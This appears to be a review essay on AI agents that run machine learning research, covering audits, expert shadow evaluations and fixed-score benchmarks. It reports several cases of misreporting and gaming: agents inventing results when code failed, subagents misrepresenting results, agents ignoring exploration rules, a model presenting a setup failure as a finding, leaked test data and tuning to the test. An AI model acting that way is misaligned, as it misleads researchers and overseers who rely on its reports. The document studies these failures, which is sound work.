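One Codex paper tested whether text describing image damage, such as blur, helps CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to classify damaged pictures. It used a single version of CLIP and one small image dataset, and reported a negative result. The report may be accurate, but it gives little idea of how another model would perform, or how CLIP would perform on larger photographs. Another Codex paper, on whether accepted answers on the programming site Stack Overflow still work after software libraries change, is presented as "A 12-Item Executable Pilot". With 12 items, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 14 percentage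 points. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave this paper 6.30, the joint highest of all 117 papers.

An audit for honesty compares a paper with the experiments the agent ran, but good research also depends on which experiments it chose to run. Planning fewer experiments probably makes honest reporting easier, because it leaves fewer failed runs and gaps in the results, but it also makes a study less likely to be conclusive. Claude Code had the fewest underpowered studies but many more mismatches than Codex. Zhang and colleagues found that both kinds of automated reviewer gave papers credit for candour about negative results, which the researchers think human reviewers would not count as a strength.

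The instructions may be part of the reason the experiments were small. The planning guidelines specified "a fixed random seed" and recommended fewer seeds, smaller models and fewer datasets if a plan would take too long. The reviewers' guidelines, by contrast, included the question of whether the results came from several seeds.

More computing power did not help Codex. Zhang and colleagues reran Codex's 24 studies in the eight fields that need graphics processors, replacing one Nvidia A6000 with eight much faster H100s (the paper's set-up description mentions only one H100) and keeping the time budget the same. The average score from the agent reviewers fell from 4.50 to 4.26. It rose slightly in three fields, stayed the same in one and fell in four. They concluded that the limit was experiment design. That is reasonable for Codex, which planned the fewest experiments, but the rerun did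 not test whether the two agents that planned more would have made better use of the hardware.

An audit can also miss a weak comparison. Claude Code's paper on how the steps of a data-cleaning process affect each other closely resembled ShapleyPipe, an existing method, but neither cited it nor used it as a baseline. Even if every number were correct, the paper could not show that it had improved on earlier work.

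### Two other counts of invented results

A year before the ResearchArena audit, *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. The benchmark has 201 research tasks from conference workshops, but the experiment stage was tested on only ten, using Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the figure is rough. When code failed to run, the agents often substituted made-up or unverified results. Language-model judges gave the ideas from most models about 8 out of 10 overall, while finished papers based on the agent's experiments scored between 5 and 6 for soundness.

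The fall from 80% to Claude Code's 31% in 2026 is not a reliable measure of progress, because the two studies used different tasks and definitions, and the 80% includes results that were invalid but not invented. Even so, the newer model probably does invent less.

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) turned eight award-winning ICML 2025 papers into research briefs and gave them to six systems, including Agent Laboratory, AI-Researcher and both versions of the AI Scientist. Of 48 attempts, three produced nothing and eight produced papers that were too short to review. Three automated reviewers from a conference on AI scientists judged the other 37, of which 10 passed. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite this result.

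Researchers who knew that AI had written the ten accepted papers then reviewed them and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations. This figure reflects the reviewers' suspicions more than actual fabrication. CycleResearcher, one of the six systems, runs no experiments, so any experimental results in its papers are unsupported, yet its papers had the lowest rate of reported fabrication, at 33%. The study mostly used GPT-4o and o3-mini, so its rates are probably a poor guide to systems that use current models.

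### Automating the audit

Reading the code behind every generated paper takes far longer than generating the papers. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, a system that automates the checking. It first extracts each claim from a paper or report, along with the dataset, settings and reported result, and looks for the code that should support it. It then runs the experiments and compares the output with the claim. It may repair a file path or a software installation but must not change the method.

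The team tested ReAgent on AutoSOTA, an automated research system that has released 188 reports with code. They could not audit 92 of the reports, in 79 cases because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Missing data and models seriously limit any audit, and Ding and colleagues found that most research systems also don't release the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

For the other 96 projects, three of the researchers established the correct answers by hand, with Claude models suggesting possible faults. They found 28 (29%) whose code conflicted with the report or had related faults. In ten of these, the code used a substantially different method from the one reported. In seven, test data or labels had leaked into training, tuning or the choice of seed. Only one had results written directly into the code.

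Only 33 of the 96 projects reproduced their reported scores. Broken evaluation code and missing files often prevented a full run, and in one project a file that should have held a trained model contained a web page. The other 63 projects therefore did not necessarily invent their scores.

Eight of the 33 reproducible projects had faults in their code, which left 25 that passed both checks. One report, for example, credited an improvement to a technique that was not in the code. Rerunning an experiment can confirm a score without revealing that the explanation for it is wrong. ReAgent caught seven of the eight faulty projects by reading their code.

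Across all 96 projects, ReAgent correctly judged whether the code had a fault 78% of the time, only slightly better than a program that passed every project, which would have been right 71% of the time. The published rates imply that ReAgent flagged 39 projects, of which 23 had real faults, and missed another five faulty projects. It did much better than Codex, which used the same model without ReAgent's structure and was right 42% of the time. A method adapted from Luo and colleagues' work flagged nearly every project.

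Detecting that code failed to run seems easier than detecting that it ran the wrong experiment. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test in which automated verifiers with access to logs caught nearly all the execution failures researchers had planted, but fewer of the conflicts between paper and code.

With so many false alarms, people still have to check the warnings. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a procedure that includes this step. Authors list the commands that should reproduce each table or figure, and under what conditions. An agent runs what it can within a set budget and reports what it could not verify. People review every problem it raises, and authors only have to respond to the problems these reviewers approve. Because of the authors' list, the agent doesn't have to guess which script belongs to which result.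 A similar list could help with checking generated papers if research systems kept one as they worked.

### Correct numbers with a wrong explanation

A paper's main conclusion can remain in doubt even after an audit confirms every number. *Position* (Eulig, 2026) studied this in a physics simulation where agents had to tell muons from electrons by the arrival times of light at a detector. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and 3 of 8 with two other models, the agent's result held up on its own data, but either its explanation did not hold up or the agent claimed that the result applied more widely than its tests could support.

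Three agents mistakenly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light than muons. At a distance of 10 metres, they found that 92% of the light in electron events arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event's duration, compared with 69% for muons. But electron events also contain far more light, including rare late arrivals that lengthen the event, so more of the light falls into its first quarter. Within a fixed window of one nanosecond from the start, muons had the higher share, 37% compared with 17%. The difference that the agents had relied on disappeared at 25 metres.

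Eulig recommends testing an agent's explanation under conditions slightly outside those the agent used, where a wrong explanation is likely to fail. His sample is small and comes from one physics task, but machine learning papers can also contain wrong explanations. In the AI Scientist's diffusion paper, the numbers in the main table matched the logs, but the enlarged input that was supposed to explain the gain had no effect.

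## Experts grading agents on their own research questions

An audit can confirm that a paper reports what its code did, but it is harder to judge whether the experiments were worth running. The people best placed to judge this have worked on the same question themselves. Kirgis and colleagues use such people as graders in what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent cannot look up its findings or have seen them in training.

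The team ran two shadow evaluations on papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, and reported the results in August 2026. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both resulting papers.

### The two questions

The first question concerned the personas of language models, meaning stable patterns of behaviour such as being cheerful or cautious. Further training on cheerful text changes a model's weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_{\text{cheerful}}$. The difference between the two is a direction, which researchers can add in any amount and combine with others:

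$$\theta=\theta_0+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{cheerful}}-\theta_0)+\beta\,(\theta_{\text{formal}}-\theta_0)$$

The agent had to find out whether such directions can describe and control a persona. It had to supply a method that works through the model's weights, unlike the usual method, activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. It also had to provide evidence on whether traits can be adjusted independently, and a test on at least one behaviour it had not trained for.

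The second question was about models for tabular data, such as TabPFN. Such a model takes labelled rows and new rows together and predicts the missing labels in one pass, without further training. If the new rows differ too much from the labelled ones, accuracy drops without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data changes harmlessly, such as when a column switches from grams to kilograms. The alarm could use the model's internal signals but not the correct labels for the new rows. The researchers also wanted the method to exploit something particular to these models, and to do worse or fail on older kinds of classifier.

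### Six days with Claude Opus 4.8

Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that works with models from several companies. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for graphics processors, a Linux machine and access to the open web. An agent could check its remaining time and money at any time and hand work to subagents, which are further agents with their own tasks. One subagent served as a reviewer and saw only the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside automated reviewers.

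The papers' authors wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped to set the budgets. During the runs, people stepped in for three reasons:

- A bug in OpenClaw crashed sessions. The team's fix restarted the agent with a short summary of the error, which cost it some of its accumulated context. This happened 14 times in the tabular run and five times in the personas run.
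- The original deadline was five days. Both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject", so the team gave them another 24 hours.
- The drafts were barely readable, so the team asked for a clearer rewrite.

None of this help affected the substance of the research, so these runs were much closer to unaided work than the Zochi and ALIFE papers were.

### Two rejections

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tabular paper |
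|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the personas paper. The agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and its results did not extend to a larger set of ten. The agent measured each trait mainly by the share of generated words on a list for that trait. A model trained on cheerful text will use more words from a cheerful list, so Africa thought the measure might be circular.

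The agent's results also suggested that steering through weights is no better than activation steering when both methods have equal capacity, and Africa saw little practical use for what remained. This criticism is a bit harsh, because the researchers had told the agent to work with weights, and finding no advantage is a kind of answer.

One result did interest him. It concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. When the agent trained a model on only the style of such answers, the bad behaviour did not spread.

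Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the tabular paper, which claimed that a model's internal signals give no advantage in detecting harmful shifts. The agent had tried only a handful of signals. Nguyen knew from his own work that those signals fail, but he called generalizing from them "a huge leap". The paper also concluded that no alarm can detect a change in how labels depend on the inputs if the inputs themselves look the same. This is nearly a truism, because an alarm without access to labels has no change to observe.

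The agent offered a simpler test instead, based on the model's confidence. The paper described it inconsistently. On one reading, the alarm goes off when average confidence falls by more than a threshold τ between the reference rows $R$ and the new rows $D$:

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}c(x)-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}c(x)>\tau$$

Here $c(x)$ is the model's confidence in its prediction for row $x$. Nguyen pointed out that on this reading the test is exactly an earlier published method, and that on the other reading it is a fraction of a different one. The question also required using something particular to TabPFN, which the test does not do. The test beat two established detectors on artificial shifts, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its AUROC dropped to 0.60 on real shifts. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

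### Good engineering and familiar ideas

The agents' literature reviews impressed both graders, as did their use of hundreds of processor-hours on real experiments. When four rented machines kept crashing, the tabular agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. Later, when a replication on a second tabular model seemed to overturn its main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle the agents could not overcome.

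The agents' first hypotheses were also good. Africa and Nguyen both saw ideas similar to their own early approaches. So the runs started roughly where the experts had and went wrong afterwards.

### From ambitious ideas to narrow ones

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and found five recurring failures. The agents judged poorly what a publishable result requires, showed little creativity in repairing weak designs, were slow to abandon dead ends, used time and money poorly, and drifted from their instructions.

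The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours on open exploration and try three methods. It tried the first, saw basic positive results, and settled on it after five hours without pursuing the others. It hoped its main finding would be that a trait carries over to behaviours outside its training, but it found no such effect in an early test and dropped the claim. It then put far more computing into the negative finding, repeating it on several sizes of the Qwen model and on Llama 3.

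The internal reviewer gave the first draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer wanted. A comparison with a rival steering method, on an equal training budget, then overturned the paper's main claim. The agent used the extra day to run one last test, which tried a new method for nine hours on three processors. The method failed, and the agent recorded this and finished, having used just over a third of its model credits.

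The tabular agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. More than 100 hours remained before the original deadline, but it never tried a new approach. It decided that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper with a negative result. Ten rounds of review and revision followed, each ending in a "Weak Reject". When the agent submitted its final draft, it still had two hours and 59% of its credits left, or nearly $1,800.

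In both runs, the early tests were too weak to support the decisions based on them. They used small, artificial or hand-picked data, so a failed test was only weak evidence against an idea. Each agent also started with its most ambitious hypothesis and dropped ideas after one weak test, which left it with the least interesting ones. Africa noticed in a progress report that the hypotheses became narrower and duller as the run went on.

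The agents' internal reviewer raised several of the experts' main criticisms and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. For example, it criticized the personas agent for hand-picking its traits and told the tabular agent that a few failed statistics do not prove that internal signals are useless. But it listed these points alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. When serious objections required different data or a new design, the agents narrowed a claim or added a caveat instead. Both agents also gave too much weight to the lenient Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

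Kirgis and colleagues suggest that current models may find judging research easier than producing it. If so, a good automated judge could help train better research agents. But they acknowledge that both papers deserved rejection, so the reviews may have been uniformly harsh rather than perceptive.

Some failures were more mundane. The team required at least 48 hours of exploration unless a subagent rated the exploration as sufficient. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on and later ignored them. Only one agent used its paid credit for the best outside reviewer. Both final papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread. The personas paper cited 16 works, compared with 52 in the original paper, and the tabular paper cited 36, compared with 69.

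The unspent money is harder to explain, since the agents checked their budgets often. The team guesses that models have learned from human writing how much a person can do in a few hours, and underestimate what an agent can do in that time, when it could read and revise a whole paper hundreds of times.

### Negative results, honestly reported

The team read the agents' code and raw model calls and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments behind the papers' conclusions. The agents tended to start with claims that would have made attractive papers and drop them when the evidence didn't support them. The agents also supplied a script that reproduces every result. Nguyen gave the tabular paper the lowest possible overall score but praised its honest account of its limitations.

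This is a much better record than in the ResearchArena audit, where 31% of Claude Code's papers did not match their artifacts. The difference may come partly from supervision inside the scaffold. Subagents invented or misrepresented a result five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught each case before the final draft. One agent did save an access token in its code repository, a common but risky security mistake.

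Some of the collaborators thought settling early on a negative result was itself a way of gaming the task. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report failure instead, so a negative result was the easiest honest paper to write. Human researchers might do the same under that deadline, though with 100 hours left they would probably try something else first.

### The same question with GPT-5.6 Sol

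The failures might have come from OpenClaw or from Claude, so the team repeated the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. If the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the draft and the scaffold sent the agent back to work.

This agent had the opposite problem with money. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It used most of the money to test hypotheses and scaled up a candidate solution only when little was left. It then had a few hundred dollars for writing, and its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. Like Claude, it ran underpowered experiments and honestly reported a negative finding. It improved on Claude in one respect, by finding and using a dataset with a real shift.

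The run makes it unlikely that the OpenClaw bug caused the failures. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that larger budgets would have helped, partly because the Claude agents left so much of their budgets unspent. That reasoning does not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran out of credits.

More reasoning per step helps. In two earlier dry runs, Opus 4.8 with its reasoning turned off skimmed the literature and returned papers so poor that the team did not send them to the authors. A better scaffold might also help, but the team had little success getting one from a stronger model, Claude Fable 5. It read the logs of the dry runs and rewrote many of the scaffold's rules, often based on a single example, much as the agents themselves tend to draw large conclusions from small tests.

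### What the collaborators expected

Twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy predicted the outcome before the main runs. They knew the details of the scaffold but not the research questions.

| Possible outcome | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least a weak accept from the original authors | Median probability 30% | Both papers rejected |
| A novel, defensible answer, or one that impresses the reviewer | Median probability 60% | Minor findings of interest, but no real answer |
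| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not take | 10 of 12 expected them | Found in both runs |
| A loop of errors the agent cannot resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | One bug, which people fixed |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 expected it | None found |
| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 expected them | Both papers over the page limit |

Forecasts of the chance of acceptance ranged from 10% or less (two people) to 95% (one person). Seven of the twelve named creativity and judgment as the most likely cause of failure, and the team later described the results the same way. The group was too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty. If agents in 2026 are better engineers than specialists expect but no better at choosing what to do, it is easy to either overestimate or underestimate them.

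### How much two papers can establish

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. At a conference that accepts one submission in four, two ordinary human submissions would both be rejected 56% of the time, and at the forecasters' median of 30% the chance of two rejections is about even. Nguyen and Africa's scores and reasons are more informative. They rated neither paper near the borderline, and they rejected both for faults that anyone in the field can assess, such as generalising from a handful of failures.

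The lack of blinding is a real problem, because both graders knew that a machine had written the paper and had already answered the question themselves. Africa commented that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, though he said he would leave this comment out of a real review. He was also one of the twelve forecasters. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, coauthored the original tabular paper. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced how they designed the test and read the logs.

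They released the reviews, the survey and much of the other material, including the agent's paper that scored 2, so that outsiders could check their interpretation. For the tabular question, they withheld the agent's paper, which scored 1, and the detailed logs because the original paper was still unpublished in August.

The test shows that the agents fell short of a finished conference paper, which is the standard that matters for end-to-end systems. But it lacked a comparison group of researchers given six days on the same questions, which would have helped most. The original authors had months, and a good doctoral student with a week and a new topic might also have handed in something those authors would reject.

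Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model at that time, and that a failure is most useful when someone repeats the test on new models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on the tabular question, also produced some of their own agents' results in optimisation and physical science. These results are compatible with the failure, because a proof has a clear test of success, whereas the tabular agent had to decide what would count as a convincing detector.

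Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. They did not use Fable 5 for the research itself because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has graded newer models on the work its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a round from October 2026 in *The Epoch Brief*, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It attempted each task once, without human help.

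Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. A score is the share of items on a task's rubric that the work satisfies, and Epoch could hand a task over to the model only if the score were 100%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would reject or send back all of that work. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have satisfied the easier items.

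A model can have a high average rubric score and still leave most tasks incomplete. If a rubric had ten items and a model had an independent 65% chance of satisfying each, it would satisfy all ten only about 1% of the time. Even at 90% per item, it would do so about 35% of the time.

The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. In research design, they could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An artifact audit might pass such a report, but a researcher who knows the field would probably suspect the setup at once.

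Epoch published another round in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

Mantell and Stewart report that in the October round, the models fell short on open-ended tasks that needed broader judgment, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting results. The shadow evaluations had a similar result, although the October round used newer models, different tasks and different graders, so the problem probably isn't limited to Opus 4.8 or to two unrepresentative questions. However, much of Epoch's work is analysis and communication, and only part of it resembles a machine learning study.

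Epoch's tasks also get harder as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. When a test drops the tasks that models have mastered, models will tend to fall short on the rest, even as they become able to do more of the job.

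## Research tasks scored by a fixed measure

In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide what would count as a convincing answer. Many other tests give the agent a problem and a score to improve, with the scoring method fixed in advance. Two early examples are RE-Bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025). In RE-Bench, agents and human experts attempt seven engineering problems under time limits. In PaperBench, agents replicate published papers and a judge grades the results. On some newer tasks, agents have beaten experienced researchers.

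### One file and one number

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gives a coding agent a single file to edit, which contains a small language model and its training code. A second file, which the agent must leave alone, prepares the data and measures the result. Each experiment has four steps:

1. The agent changes the training file.
2. The software trains the model for five minutes.
3. It measures how well the model predicts text from outside the training data.
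4. If the result beats the previous best, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it returns to the earlier version.

The measure is bits per byte, and lower is better:

$$\text{bpb}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t}\log_2 p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the next piece of text, $p$ is the probability the model gave it, and $B$ is the length of the whole text in bytes. Dividing by bytes keeps scores comparable when the agent changes how the model splits text into pieces. Because training time is limited, a larger model has to make up for its slower training. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

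Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Some of these could be luck, because a loop that keeps every new best result also keeps lucky runs. If none of the 700 changes had any effect and the scores varied only at random, the average number of new bests would still be

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{701}\approx 6.1$$

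Together, the 20 changes sped up training of a larger model by 11%. This is better evidence because the agent had not used that model to choose the changes.

Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. Still, some of the gains come from ordinary tuning. In repeated runs of Karpathy's loop reported in *Rehearse* (2026), with 30 minutes per experiment, the plain version lowered bits per byte by an average of 7.1% after 100 experiments. The largest single change was a smaller batch size (fewer training examples per update), which a conventional search over settings could also have found. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar loop to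 improve three public training programs, mainly by applying and combining known techniques.

The agent loop may add little. Smith had a language model write programs that find recurring patterns in DNA, and tested ten versions of an agent loop. Seven did no better than drawing separate programs from the same model and keeping the best. The most elaborate version did worse than this sampling and used seven to eight times as much text. This was only one task, but it illustrates how a fixed score lets software pick the best of many attempts by comparing their scores alone.

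### Training a small model in ten hours

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a base model, a benchmark to improve on, and ten hours with one H100 processor. The agents had to find their own training data and write all the code. The test covered four small base models and seven benchmarks.

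In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model's programming ability. Claude started training the model on about 203,000 examples, but the training timed out after almost six hours, less than 40% complete. Claude then switched to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and trained again on 30,000. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%.

The table gives scores in percent, averaged over the four base models. The first column is a weighted average of all seven benchmarks.

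| Version of the model | All seven | Function calling | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 12.8 |
| Base model with examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| After training by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 24.7 |
| Official version from the developer | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 71.5 |

Opus 4.6 was the best agent, but almost all of its lead over an untrained model with examples in the prompt came from function calling (writing correct requests to other software). On the other six benchmarks, it was slightly ahead on two and behind on four. Much of the remaining gain over the plain base model may therefore come from learning the expected answer format.

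Agents beat the official models in a few narrow cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. Google had much more computing power but was building a general assistant, whereas the agent had to improve only one score.

Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports November results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex averaged 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version and 4.5% for the base model. It still trailed the official version badly in creative writing, at 14% to 49%. Results for one base model can't be compared directly with the March average, but agents have clearly improved at more than function calling.

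### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which makes many mistakes. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The strong model had to learn which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

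$$\text{PGR}=\frac{a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{teacher}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}}-a_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a student at 70% would have a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they could invent their own methods. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test.

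People gave each agent a different research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and ended with a lower score. The team also put substantial effort into designing the datasets and the score, which Import AI (2026) overlooks when it calls choosing directions the only meaningful role people played in the research.

In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten measurable faults in language models, such as deception. The best methods significantly reduced these faults while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

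### Who designs better experiments?

Success at post-training depends on coding as well as research judgment. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research designed *TasteVal* to measure how well a model chooses experiments and interprets their results. Its eight open-ended tasks include selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports back. The model sees validation scores but not test scores. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time on one H100, or after 120 hours in total.

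Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks under the same limits and with the same coding agent, at least two per task. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline, and Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score $s$:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

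They set $s$ to the lower of the two final scores and counted the full 40 hours for whichever finished lower. If a model took 20 hours to match the expert's final score, its multiplier would be 40/20 = 2.

Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was probably more efficient than the best expert attempts, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

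The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before then. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because late improvements usually take the most computing. If each doubling of computing adds the same amount to a score, a model that is twice as efficient will finish with a score only that much higher.

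The experts were still better at deciding whether a gain was real. The strongest ones began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

### ScientistTwo

Google Cloud AI Research released ScientistTwo in September 2026. It writes complete papers, but each study has a fixed target, which is to beat a published method on that method's own benchmarks. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, took 107 problems from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026. The system ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and worked through each problem in six steps:

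1. **Ideas.** Agents list the published method's limitations, propose ways to overcome them and rank the ideas by novelty.
2. **Trials.** The system reproduces the published result on part of the benchmark and tests each idea there. A critic agent discards the idea, asks for more tuning or sends it on to the full benchmark.
3. **Refinement.** The system develops new ideas from earlier successes and failures, and also tries some of its unused first ideas. An agent then picks the best idea that succeeded on the full benchmark.
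4. **Ablations.** The system runs ablations on the new method. It can revise the method in response and keeps the revision only if the results improve.
5. **Writing.** A language model drafts the paper, and an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer scores it. The system runs further experiments to answer the criticisms, until the score reaches 8 out of 10 or it runs out of rounds.
6. **Final review.** Another agent accepts the paper or sends the method back for improvement.

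The ablation step fixes a weakness of the AI Scientist, which runs its ablations too late to redesign the main experiments. A full study took two to three days and cost about $3,800.

ScientistTwo improved on the published result in 86 of the 107 problems (80.4%). The average relative gain was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains pull up the average. Both figures leave out the 21 failures, and counting those as zero would lower the average to about 20%. Relative gains can also exaggerate small differences. For example, a rise from 2% to 3% accuracy is a 50% gain.

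One of the new methods, DynaSpec-RAG, forecasts time series by looking up similar stretches of past data. It splits these into slow and fast patterns and sets how much weight to give each. Its average squared error over seven datasets was 0.1892, 2.5% below the 0.1940 of the best earlier method, though it did slightly worse on one dataset, electricity use. The method is a plausible small advance on an existing line of work.

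These claims rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The code reproduces the reported scores | 49 of 49 papers | Reruns of the code |
| The new method beats the published one | 86 of 107 problems | The system's own experiments, judged by its critic agent |
| Average size of the gain | 25.2% | A language model reading the papers' result tables |
| The paper deserves acceptance | 72.1% of 86 papers | Stanford Agentic Reviewer, reading the manuscript |
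| The paper is as good as the human one | Average preference of 3.0 out of 5, meaning parity | Nine human reviewers, 33 papers |

The reruns were part of an integrity audit that covered only the papers on ICML problems. The audit also found no rule-breaking code, no invented references among 1,814, and no mismatch between a paper's described method and its code. Earlier versions of the system did worse. Before agents checked and corrected the papers, 11 of the 49 papers described a method that did not match the code. The final papers did well partly because the system had already run the same kinds of checks on them.

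A successful rerun is good evidence that ScientistTwo did not invent its scores. It is weaker evidence for the size of a gain, because the system reports the successful idea that scored highest on the full benchmark, and a rerun would not show how much this selection inflated the score.

The review scores are the weakest part of the evidence because automated reviewers are poor at separating good papers from bad. ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of ScientistTwo's papers, but ScientistTwo had revised them to satisfy ScholarPeer. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was not used in writing the papers, gave them an average of 5.7 out of 10. On the ICML problems, it accepted 69% of ScientistTwo's papers and 97% of the published papers, all of which were ICML spotlights.

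### Why a fixed score helps

The most direct evidence comes from four *TasteVal* tasks that have a second version, in which the validation data is hidden and models are not told how success will be measured. On this version, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06, though with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this harder version, so its multipliers understate how the models would compare with people. Both models usually built their own test data, but results on Opus 4.5's data often predicted the real score poorly.

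An agent with a score can see within minutes whether a change helped, so it has time to try many bad ideas. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no score, and they gave up on ideas after weak tests of their own. ScientistTwo moves on only when its new method beats the published one. It also starts from a problem already judged worth publishing at a leading conference, along with suitable datasets and baselines. In mathematics, AI has settled long-open problems where a computer can check the proof.

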